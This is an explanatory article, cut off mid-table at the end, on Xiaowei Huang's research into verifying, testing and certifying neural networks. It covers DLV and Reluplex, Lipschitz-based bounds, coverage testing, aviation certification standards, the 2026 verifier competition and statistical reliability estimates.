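# Xiaowei Huang on verifying and certifying neural networks

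## The verification problem and the 2017 method

Xiaowei Huang is a professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool. He works on showing that neural networks are safe enough for uses in which a mistake could injure someone, such as driving a car. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts on examples, rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. This makes it hard to know what the network will do with an input that was not among those examples, and harder still to prove it.

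Huang came to this problem from logic. The bibliography dblp lists him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jinan University and the University of New South Wales, as well as at Oxford and Liverpool. Much of the earlier work on his University of Liverpool homepage concerns multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots each act on what they know. He studied logics for stating what such agents know and can achieve, and model checking, which automatically searches a system's possible states for violations of a stated property. An image classifier comes with neither the written property nor the manageable set of states that model checking requires.

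At Oxford, Huang still tried to apply exhaustive checking to such classifiers. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues described a way to search the region around an image for misclassifications, and a tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), that carries out the search. They presented the paper in 2017 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification.

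### Adversarial examples and the missing specification

An image classifier passes pixel values through layers of neurons to produce a label. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

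Even accurate classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would label them as before, but the network labels them differently. Huang and colleagues show slightly altered pictures of cars that a highly trained network classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. Such pictures often also fool a second network with a different design and training data.

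In a later talk, *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, Huang writes one of the earliest attacks as an optimisation problem. The problem is to find, for an image x and a wrong label t, the change r with the smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that x + r is still a valid image and the network labels it t. Minimising the length is meant to keep a human viewer's judgement of the image unchanged, but the calculation uses distance as a proxy for that judgement and involves no human.

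The substitution is hard to avoid, because verification needs a statement to verify. For a sorting routine, we can easily state that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Nobody can write the equivalent for "this picture shows a car". In the notation of the 2017 paper, f is the function by which people label images, and the only way to evaluate it is to ask a person. The network, f̂, approximates f from a finite set of training examples.

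Huang and his co-authors therefore settled for local robustness, the property that a network gives the same label to every input in a small region around a given input x, so that f̂(y) = f̂(x) for every y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ d. The user chooses the distance d and is responsible for ensuring that a person would give every input within it the same label. Local robustness is much weaker than correctness, since a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign throughout the region is still locally robust there. A result for one photograph also doesn't carry over to another. They accepted this restriction deliberately because they wanted a verdict on an individual decision, whereas the usual measure averages the error over all the inputs a system might receive. Huang returned to averages in his later work.

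An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, seems like the right tool. The user writes constraints describing how each neuron depends on the previous layer, then adds that the input lies in the region and that its label differs from the original one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they are an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the result is a deterministic guarantee that no failure exists in the region examined.

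Verification is difficult because it can take so much computation. Each ReLU passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so a solver that works through the cases may face 2ⁿ of them for n neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

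### The search

Huang and colleagues replaced the continuous region with a finite set of points and used the solver Z3 on one layer at a time.

The user fixes a region η around the image, defined over either the pixels or the activations of a hidden layer. The region is safe if the network gives every point in it the same label. The user also supplies manipulations, which are operations that move a point by a set amount. In DLV, a manipulation raises or lowers one or more of the dimensions under study by a fixed step (a dimension is one pixel value or one neuron's activation). Two dimensions give eight manipulations, because each dimension can go up, go down or stay the same, and the combination in which both stay the same is excluded.

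A sequence of manipulations from the original point to the edge of the region forms what Huang and his co-authors call a ladder. Each rung allows a choice of next manipulation, so the ladders branch into a tree. The tree must be complete, meaning that every permitted manipulation at every rung continues some ladder. It must also be covering, meaning that the boxes spanned by the manipulations must together fill the region. If the label does not change along any ladder in such a tree, the network is safe with respect to the manipulations.

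By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the region is safe, it is safe along every ladder. The converse can fail, because the label might change and change back between two neighbouring rungs. The method therefore requires minimal manipulations, which cannot be broken into two finer ones that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. If every manipulation is minimal, checking the two ends is enough to catch any change in the box between them, so by Theorem 2 a finite search that finds no change of label proves the region safe.

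For pixels, minimal steps exist in principle. A stored colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value lies between two that differ by one. Huang and his co-authors describe a search in unit steps as exhaustive but impractical. Even if only ten pixel values can each change by up to five levels in either direction, there are 11¹⁰ images to check, or about 26 billion.

They therefore start with coarse manipulations and refine them in deeper layers. The region in layer k must cover the region in layer k − 1 when mapped back, and each manipulation in layer k − 1 must break up into a sequence of manipulations in layer k. If both conditions hold, safety with respect to the manipulations at layer k implies safety with respect to those at layer k − 1 (Theorem 3), and the search moves to the next layer until it finds a misclassification or reaches the output. A change of label in a hidden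 layer counts only if an actual image produces those activations, so DLV works back towards the pixels to find one and discards the point if there is none.

DLV reduces the number of dimensions by keeping only those whose activations lie furthest from the layer's average, on the reasoning that they carry the most explicit information and are the most likely to flip the label. It then divides them into small groups, or features, and treats the features as independent. One problem of size 2^(d₁+…+dₘ) becomes m problems of sizes 2^d₁ to 2^dₘ. In an experiment on handwritten digits, with 150 dimensions in groups of five, this meant thirty problems of size 32 instead of one of size 2^150, a number with 46 digits. Huang and his co-authors do not prove that the features are independent, and the assumption is not obviously safe, since neighbouring neurons in an image network take input from overlapping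 patches of the picture.

### A two-dimensional example

The paper's smallest experiment illustrates the refinement. The authors trained a network on 5,000 points to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network had two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons each and two outputs, and was more than 99% accurate.

They took the input (3.59, 1.11) and allowed each coordinate to move by up to 1, which gives the region [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]. With a step of 1, the eight manipulations lead to the four corners of this square and the midpoints of its sides. All eight points have the same label as the centre, so the network meets the definition of safety for this input with respect to these manipulations. However, the network is not actually safe, because the label changes elsewhere in the square.

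DLV selected two neurons in the first hidden layer, 17 and 19, and let their activations vary by 3.6 and 3.52. Mapped back to the plane, the manipulations of these neurons gave different points from before, and one of those points had the other label, so the search had found a misclassification.

This example, simple enough to draw on paper, shows that going one layer deeper can help and that a "safe" verdict can be false when the steps are too coarse. If the verdict at the first hidden layer had also been "safe", the researchers would have needed minimality to know whether to believe it.

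### Experiments on images

Huang and his colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, against four image classifiers. Three of them classify images from standard datasets: handwritten digits from MNIST, small colour photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10, and 43 kinds of traffic sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The fourth, VGG16, is a large network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The parameter count for the traffic-sign network comes from Huang's December 2017 talk, *Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (Huang, 2017).

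| Network | Parameters | Most dimensions searched | Time to find an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | 150, first hidden layer | up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | 500, first hidden layer | seconds to 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 571,723 | 1,000, first hidden layer | seconds to about 20 minutes |
| VGG16 | 138,357,544 | 20,000, second layer | no time reported |

Most MNIST images changed label within 100 altered dimensions, and some within 30. With a cap of 40 dimensions, DLV could work through every layer to the output and return "safe". DLV took about 20 minutes to make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 with confidence 0.79, when it had recognised the original with confidence 1.0. Making the network classify a limit of 80 as a limit of 30, with confidence 0.99, took seconds. On VGG16, one street sign was classified as a "bird house" after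 changes to 6,346 activations, while a second kept its label throughout a search of 20,000.

These successes are mostly in falsification, the search for an input that breaks the property. The authors compared DLV with two other falsification methods on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses partial derivatives to choose a few influential pixels to change, and its parameter θ sets how much each pixel may change. The authors ran DLV in a mode that takes features in one fixed order and varied the number of dimensions it could alter.

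| Method and setting | Success rate | Average L² distance | Average L¹ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

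JSMA performed best. It succeeded about as often as DLV at its most generous setting, with changes less than half as large and in similar time by the authors' estimate. In a test on just one image, of a 7, a different mode of DLV that tries features in many orders beat JSMA, with an L² distance of 0.14 against 0.17.

The case for DLV therefore has to rest on its ability to show that no adversarial example exists, which an attack cannot do. When searching 150 dimensions, DLV found no adversarial example for 21% of the images, while JSMA at its stronger setting failed on only 1%. DLV therefore missed existing adversarial examples for about a fifth of the sample. This does not refute the theorems, since the fixed-order mode does not search exhaustively and the region lay in a hidden layer. But it does show that a failed search of 150 dimensions is weak evidence that the image as a whole has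 no adversarial examples.

### How far the guarantee reaches

According to the paper's abstract, the search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists within "the given region and family of manipulations". The guarantee does not extend to other regions or manipulations.

The authors concede that for a network of realistic size nobody can determine whether a set of manipulations is minimal. Their partial remedy is refinement from layer to layer, but precise refinement produced steps so small that the search became impractical, so they used an approximate version. Instead of reproducing a manipulation from the previous layer exactly, it only has to land inside a box whose opposite corners are within a tolerance ε of each other. In the two-dimensional example ε was 0.1. In the image experiments both ε and the step were 1.0, so a selected activation in the starting layer could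 keep its original value, rise by one or fall by one. The argument that pixels are discrete does not make these steps minimal, because the searches in the table above began in hidden layers, where a step of 1.0 has no particular connection with a single level of colour.

The search also covered only a small part of the first layer. For MNIST, it covered at most 150 of 21,632 dimensions (0.7%), and for VGG16, 20,000 of 3,211,264 (0.6%). A heuristic chose these dimensions, which is a sensible way to find adversarial examples, but proving that none exist requires covering the other 99% too.

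Huang and his co-authors write in their conclusion that verification is "exponential in the number of features and has prohibitive complexity for larger images", although using features was supposed to reduce the computation. The likely explanation is that the thirty small problems stay small as long as the search takes the features in one fixed sequence, but a search that tries every sequence loses this benefit.

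On real images, DLV systematically searched a chosen part of a hidden layer at a coarse resolution. Its deterministic guarantee held only in theory, for steps that nobody could check.

### Reluplex and the verifiers before it

Katz and colleagues presented their solver at the same conference and made a related objection. They wrote that a "safe" result from DLV depends on the assumption that the finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite regions. Their own method does not pick points, so it leaves no gaps in the region it checks.

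Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, to ReLUs. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. The algorithm temporarily allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases at a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. Often, once it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds it had derived made splitting on the rest unnecessary.

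The test case was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU neurons. Unlike classifying photographs, this task has something close to a specification, because an engineer can write down that an intruder directly ahead must never produce the advice "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved two properties of this kind for 42 of the networks, one in roughly eight hours of computing and the other in roughly three and a half. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the table.

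They also tested local robustness, and the proof time rose sharply with the size of the change allowed. Proving that no change of up to 0.01 in any coordinate of one input alters the advice took six seconds. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex handles only ReLUs and encodes the entire network, and that their MNIST network has 630,016 ReLU neurons, compared with 300 in the Reluplex work. They added that the benefit of treating continuous regions directly was "not yet clear". They are right about the difference in size, but the comparison is misleading because DLV could load a far larger network by examining only a small part of it. The benefit of treating continuous regions is visible in their own two-dimensional example, where checking individual points missed what lay between them. Reluplex, however, computes with rounded numbers, and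 Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their precautions against rounding error do not guarantee sound results. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

Both groups had earlier work to build on. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had published a verifier in 2010, also at CAV. It replaces the network with a coarser model, built so that the network is safe whenever the model is, and refines the model whenever it produces a false alarm. According to Huang and colleagues, it could handle networks of up to six neurons, three of them hidden. In *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blogger noted that Pulina and Tacchella's network, which predicted the position of a robot arm, had learned from 141 examples, and that "safe" meant only that the output stayed within set bounds.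 The blogger could not see how to define safety for a classifier. The first version of the DLV paper, which defined it as local robustness, appeared the following month.

Huang says on his homepage that his group was "among the first to apply SMT-based verification to deep neural networks". The claim is fair if the stress is on "deep". Pulina and Tacchella had a paper with "SMT solvers" in its title by 2011, but their networks stayed tiny, and the DLV paper appeared some months before Reluplex. Huang also calls SMT-based verification "the gold standard", with DLV as his example, though he says it does not scale to production networks. That description fits Reluplex better than DLV.

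## From exhaustive search to bounds, tests and a survey, 2018–2022

DLV left gaps between the points it checked, and nobody could show that its steps were small enough to rule out a change of label in those gaps. Huang's next methods address this with a limit on how fast a network's output can change. Suppose the correct label scores 0.6 higher than the next-highest label, and this margin can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from the input. Then the label cannot change within a distance of 0.3. Such a limit is called a Lipschitz constant, usually written K, and satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y in a given region.

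The same idea offered a way to avoid the heavy computation of exact verification. Solvers such as Reluplex translate the entire network into constraints. Mixed integer linear programming, another common translation, uses a variable that must equal 0 or 1 to record which of two cases each ReLU is in, so the number of combinations again grows exponentially. Huang and seven co-authors, including Kroening, estimated in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that such methods can handle at most a few thousand hidden neurons, while networks in use have millions.

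### Bounding the output with a Lipschitz constant

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, presented a tool called DeepGO. It runs the network on selected inputs and uses the Lipschitz constant K to bound how much the output can change between them, without translating the network into constraints. DeepGO is also not limited to ReLUs, because the other standard layers of a classifier have Lipschitz constants too.

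DeepGO computes the lowest and highest values that a function of the network's output can take over a region of inputs. To check local robustness, the function can be the network's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label. If the lowest value is above zero, the network gives every input in the region the correct label.

Take a single input dimension that varies from a to b. Moving right from a, the function cannot drop below a line that falls with slope K, and the same holds moving left from b. The two lines cross at the lowest value the function could possibly reach, so everywhere on [a, b]

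f(x) ≥ (f(a) + f(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2.

With K = 2, f(0) = 0.6 and f(1) = 0.8, the bound is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the margin might be negative somewhere between the two points. If a third run of the network, at the midpoint, gives f(0.5) = 0.7, the bound becomes 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 on the left half and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 on the right. Both are positive, so the three runs prove that the label is the same at every point from 0 to 1.

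DeepGO chooses its points slightly better than this. It evaluates the function where the two lines cross, at (a + b)/2 − (f(b) − f(a))/(2K), which is 0.45 in the example. If the margin there is also 0.7, the bound is 0.2 on both sides. The tool then splits whichever interval has the lowest bound and repeats. The smallest value found so far is an upper bound on the minimum, and the tool stops when the two bounds differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the margin is negative at any point it evaluates, that point is an adversarial example.

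For several dimensions, DeepGO nests one search inside another. To evaluate the outer function at one value of the first pixel, it must minimise over the second pixel, which requires minimising over the third, and so on. If each search takes ten evaluations, a plain nested search takes 10⁸ for eight pixels and 10¹⁹⁶ for a 14 × 14 image. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that distributes the evaluations more efficiently, but they also prove the problem NP-complete in the number of input dimensions that may change. The problem Reluplex solves is NP-complete in the number of neurons. DeepGO can therefore handle a deep network if only a few pixels vary, while Reluplex can handle changes to every input if the network is small.

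In experiments on six small networks with two inputs each, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average to find the output range. SHERLOCK, a tool based on mixed integer programming, took about three minutes, and Reluplex ran out of time on four of the six. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex came from an earlier paper that used a more powerful computer, but DeepGO is best suited to networks with so few inputs.

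Ruan and colleagues then trained seven networks of 5 to 19 layers on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They chose four patches of eight pixels and let every pixel in a patch take any value from black to white. For one image of a 0, the first network's confidence in the right answer started at 99.95% and could not fall below 74.36%. Confidences sum to 100%, so no other label could overtake it. For an image of a 9, changing a different patch could reduce the deepest network's confidence to 1.8%, while another network's never fell below 94.2%. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and patch.

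One weakness is the choice of K, because the bound is a proof only if K is at least as large as the true constant. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives a safe value, but it is often so large that the bounds tighten slowly. Ruan and colleagues therefore suggest estimating K by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far and multiplying it by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this preserves convergence, but their argument concerns the limit of infinitely many points, and a real search stops long before that.

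In the example above, the slope between the two endpoints is only 0.2. Doubling it gives K = 0.4 and a lower bound of 0.5, so after two evaluations the label would appear unchanged across the interval. A function whose true Lipschitz constant is 2 could still fall to −0.3 between the endpoints. CLEVER also estimates the constant from samples. In the survey, Huang and colleagues list it as giving only a statistical guarantee and cite Ian Goodfellow's objection that its bound may be wrong. They list DeepGO among methods whose bounds converge on the true value, but it belongs closer to CLEVER when K is estimated.

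Wu, Huang and colleagues applied the Lipschitz idea to a two-player game, which the survey by Huang and colleagues describes. One player selects a feature of the image, and the other changes the pixels within it. Different search algorithms compute upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and the bounds tighten as the computation continues.

### Testing and the aviation criterion

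The group also worked on testing, which provides no proof but can run on networks of realistic size. Engineers who test ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the program that their tests exercise. The simplest measure counts the statements that at least one test executes. Its counterpart for neural networks, neuron coverage, counts the neurons that at least one test switches on.

For the most critical software, aviation guidance calls for a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Consider the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4". One test makes the three conditions false, false and true, and another makes them false, true and true. Only the second condition differs, and the outcome changes from false to true, so the pair shows that the second condition can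 change the outcome by itself. Four well-chosen tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC to networks by treating a feature (a neuron or group of neurons) in one layer as the condition and a feature in the next layer as the decision. In the strictest version, a test is a pair of inputs between which every neuron in the first feature switches on or off, every other neuron in that layer stays as it was, and the feature in the next layer switches. Looser versions accept a large enough change in value instead of a switch. Even if every feature is a single neuron, two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each give a million pairs of features to cover.

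A toy network in the survey shows that MC/DC, when adapted to neural networks, can fail to isolate a cause. The network has two inputs and three neurons in each hidden layer. For the input (0, 1), the neurons of the first hidden layer compute 1, −2 and 1 before the ReLU. For (1, 0.5), they compute 4.5, −1 and −0.5, so only the third neuron has switched. In the next layer, the second neuron goes from −2 to 13.5, so this pair of inputs covers the link between the two. But the third neuron accounts for only 5 of that 15.5 rise. The rest comes from the first neuron, which stayed on while its value more than quadrupled. MC/DC can isolate a cause in ordinary software because a true-or-false condition changes only by switching, but a neuron's value can change a great deal without the neuron switching.

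The group found test inputs using concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning, and released a tool called DeepConcolic. The tool runs the network on a known input and records which ReLUs are on. With that pattern fixed, the network is a linear function of its input, so requiring a chosen neuron to switch gives linear constraints that a standard solver can handle. The solution is a new test, and the process repeats for the next uncovered target. A generated image counts as a valid test only if it lies within a set distance of a correctly labelled one, which is the same substitute for human judgement that local robustness uses.

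Huang and colleagues justified coverage with the intuition that the more of a network's behaviour the tests exercise, the lower the chance of undetected bugs. But in a 2023 paper arguing for statistical guarantees, Huang and his co-authors wrote that coverage correlates only weakly with defects. If so, high coverage shows that the testers were thorough by their own measure, but it is weak evidence of how often the network will fail.

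### The survey

The survey, published in *Computer Science Review* in 2020, covers 202 papers, most from after 2017. Huang and colleagues divide the techniques into four families: verification, testing, adversarial attack and defence, and interpretability, which covers methods meant to explain a network's decisions in terms people can follow.

Huang and his co-authors define trustworthiness as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", based on practice in the car and aircraft industries. Certification happens before a product goes on sale, when the manufacturer must show an authority such as the European Aviation Safety Agency that the product meets requirements. Explanation continues throughout the product's life, from the user manual to the formal report after an accident. The definition is useful because it specifies who the evidence is for. It also sets a standard that an attack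 cannot meet, since failing to find an adversarial example gives the authority no clear assurance.

The survey groups verification methods by the guarantee they give. Constraint solvers give deterministic guarantees. Over-approximation gives only a one-sided bound. It computes a set that contains every possible output, and proves the property if the whole set is acceptable. If some outputs in the set are unacceptable, the answer is unknown, because the network may never produce them.

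The accuracy of an over-approximation depends on what information it retains. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. A method that passes only ranges from layer to layer gives a range of −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that the two values are equal. CROWN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, bounds each neuron by linear functions, which can preserve such relationships. In 2018, one-sided methods like this could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons.

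Huang and colleagues class DLV, DeepGO and the game-based method as offering converging bounds rather than deterministic guarantees. They add that later work can guarantee that DLV's steps are minimal, the condition it was missing, if a Lipschitz constant is available. This fix is sound in principle, but it requires finding a valid constant that is small enough to be useful.

The survey ends with eleven future challenges. They include distributional shift (where inputs in use differ from the training data), runtime monitors that might detect such inputs, and the role of people working with the system. The chapter on testing raises a more basic problem for certification. Aviation and automotive standards such as DO-178C and MISRA assume software with a logical structure and a specification, and it was unclear how to extend them to neural networks, which have neither.

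### F.E.V.E.R.

Four years later, in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, a talk at a conference on formal engineering methods, Huang (2022) arranged the same techniques by what each contributes to certification. The arrangement is called F.E.V.E.R., which stands for falsification, explanation, verification, enhancement and reliability.

| Part | Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Find evidence of weaknesses | Adversarial attacks, testing, random sampling, genetic algorithms |
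| Explanation | Check that the reasons for a decision make sense | Ranking the pixels that caused a label |
| Verification | Determine whether a property holds | Constraint solving, over-approximation, global optimisation, statistical evaluation |
| Enhancement | Improve the network or its training | Adversarial training, regularisation, outlier detection |
| Reliability | Estimate the chance of failure in use | Combining robustness results with the operational profile |

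Since the survey, explanation has become part of certification, on the grounds that a network should be right for the right reasons. Huang shows images that a network labels correctly using pixels other than the ones a person would point to. Explanations also need checking, since LIME, a popular method, can give different explanations when run twice on the same prediction. Reliability, meaning how often a system will fail over a period of use, had no family of its own in the survey but has since been added.

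Huang concluded that no single tool or method can certify deep learning, largely because verification scales badly, deals mostly with robustness, and treats a network's variables as deterministic although most machine-learning problems are statistical. A certifier also has to consider generalisation to new data, poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and leaks of private information, none of which a proof of local robustness covers. Falsification finds failures without showing how many remain, and he called the contest between attack and defence "an endless game". He judged all five parts immature and the connections between them unfinished. He referred readers to the survey and to *Machine Learning Safety*, a textbook he published with Jin and Ruan in 2022, for a fuller treatment.

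### Neural network verifiers in 2026

Verification has advanced a good deal since that talk. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Vibecheck came a close second, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

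The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
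| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 |

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, and DLV had searched only a small part of it. The VGG16 problems now range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. On ACAS Xu, where some of the original proofs took days or never finished, three tools solved every problem within the time limit of about two minutes each.

However, size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved, even though each colour value could change by only 1/255 of its range. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a ReLU network, and the benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, also leaves out the easy cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to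 interpret. ACT came tenth overall, and the benchmark would rarely expose a tool that wrongly answered "safe", because it excludes images with known adversarial examples.

Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but involves a trade-off. Ladner and colleagues report results for a benchmark of image classifiers trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, the best classifier labels 83.54% of images correctly at one width, and the verifier can certify 66.04%. At another width, the figures are 85.37% and 60.28%. For changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy is about 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

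Most of the image problems still concern local robustness. Other problems come closer to a real specification, such as keeping a predicted power-grid setting within physical limits or showing that a controller keeps a drone stable. One benchmark uses sentences put to chatbots, but the network being verified is a small classifier with a single hidden layer, and the proof does not cover the language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

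Rounding error, which affected Reluplex, also remains a problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints very slightly, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly. α,β-CROWN still received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check. NNV, which came fifth, now has a sampling-based method for larger networks and inputs, but this method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

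## The turn to statistical guarantees, 2020–2025

By the end of 2021, Huang no longer thought that anyone could remove every error from a neural network. In *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning*, Huang (2021) told a workshop that adversarial examples are inherent to deep learning and that researchers should aim for an acceptable level of safety. He also wanted them to consider how people use a network and how its developers built it, as certifiers of ordinary software do.

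### Certification and learned components

In his 2022 talk, Huang defined assurance as a description of the processes that good developers should follow, backed by evidence from the whole life cycle that they followed them. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, applies this idea at five levels, from A for software whose failure could cause a crash to E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. At the stricter levels, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. ISO 26262 has a comparable scale for cars, adapted from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems.

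Neural networks break this trail because no particular weight implements "recognise a pedestrian" in the way that particular lines of code sound an alarm below 500 feet. The standards also deal mainly with malfunctions, whereas a network that misreads a sign may be running as its developers built it. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) complain that such standards offer only high-level principles and leave developers to work out the methods.

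Huang contributes to an effort to fill this gap for aviation. In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, set up a joint committee, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114. The committee began with a gap analysis of why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The committee is now writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

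The committee described its draft standard in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may use it only up to level C, which rules out software whose failure could cause a crash. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December. SAE International's guidance for cars, *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), is looser, with no mandatory requirements.

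### Reliability as a weighted sum

The safety standard IEC 61508 measures some systems by the probability that they fail when called upon. From 2020, Huang, Xingyu Zhao and others adapted this measure to classifiers. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define λ as the probability that a network misclassifies the next input it receives in use. λ depends on the operational profile, the probability with which each input occurs, so the same network can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

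The model divides the input space into small cells and adds up their contributions:

λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell's inputs that the network gets wrong. A made-up example with three cells shows how the sum works.

| Cell | Share of inputs (Opᵢ) | Failure rate (λᵢ) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
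| Less common | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The network fails on 1.32% of inputs, and about three-quarters of the failures come from the rarest cell. Testing only the common cell would give a failure rate of 0.1%.

To count failures, the researchers need to know the correct label in each cell. They rely on the observation that images with different labels lie some minimum distance apart, so all inputs in a small enough cell should share the same true label, which one labelled example can supply. λᵢ therefore includes errors where the network gives the same wrong label throughout a cell, which local robustness does not measure.

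The researchers estimate Opᵢ by kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability over each recorded input and adds the humps together. They estimate λᵢ by running the network on random points in the cell.

Many cells contain no labelled example. For these, Dong and colleagues have the network label random points, and they treat its most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the model records no failures there. The researchers concede that treating the most common answer as correct is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

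Their tests on artificial two-dimensional data suggest it matters. With dense training data, they estimated λ at 0.52%, and the test error was 0.79%. With sparse training data, which should leave more cells empty, they estimated λ at 0.83%, but the test error was 8%. They attributed the lower estimates to the networks' robustness. But if the test points are typical of use, the test error is also an estimate of λ, and the nearly tenfold gap in the sparse case is a reason to distrust the model.

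The confidence bounds should also be read with care. In another of these examples, the estimate is 0.489% and the reported 97.5% upper confidence bound is 0.490%. With the variance the paper lists, its formula gives a bound of 0.88%, unless the listed variance is actually a standard deviation.

Images have too many possible cells to examine, so the team compressed each image into a few numbers, estimated the profile from those, and sampled cells around known images. They compared ordinary networks with ones trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training.

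| Network | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% |
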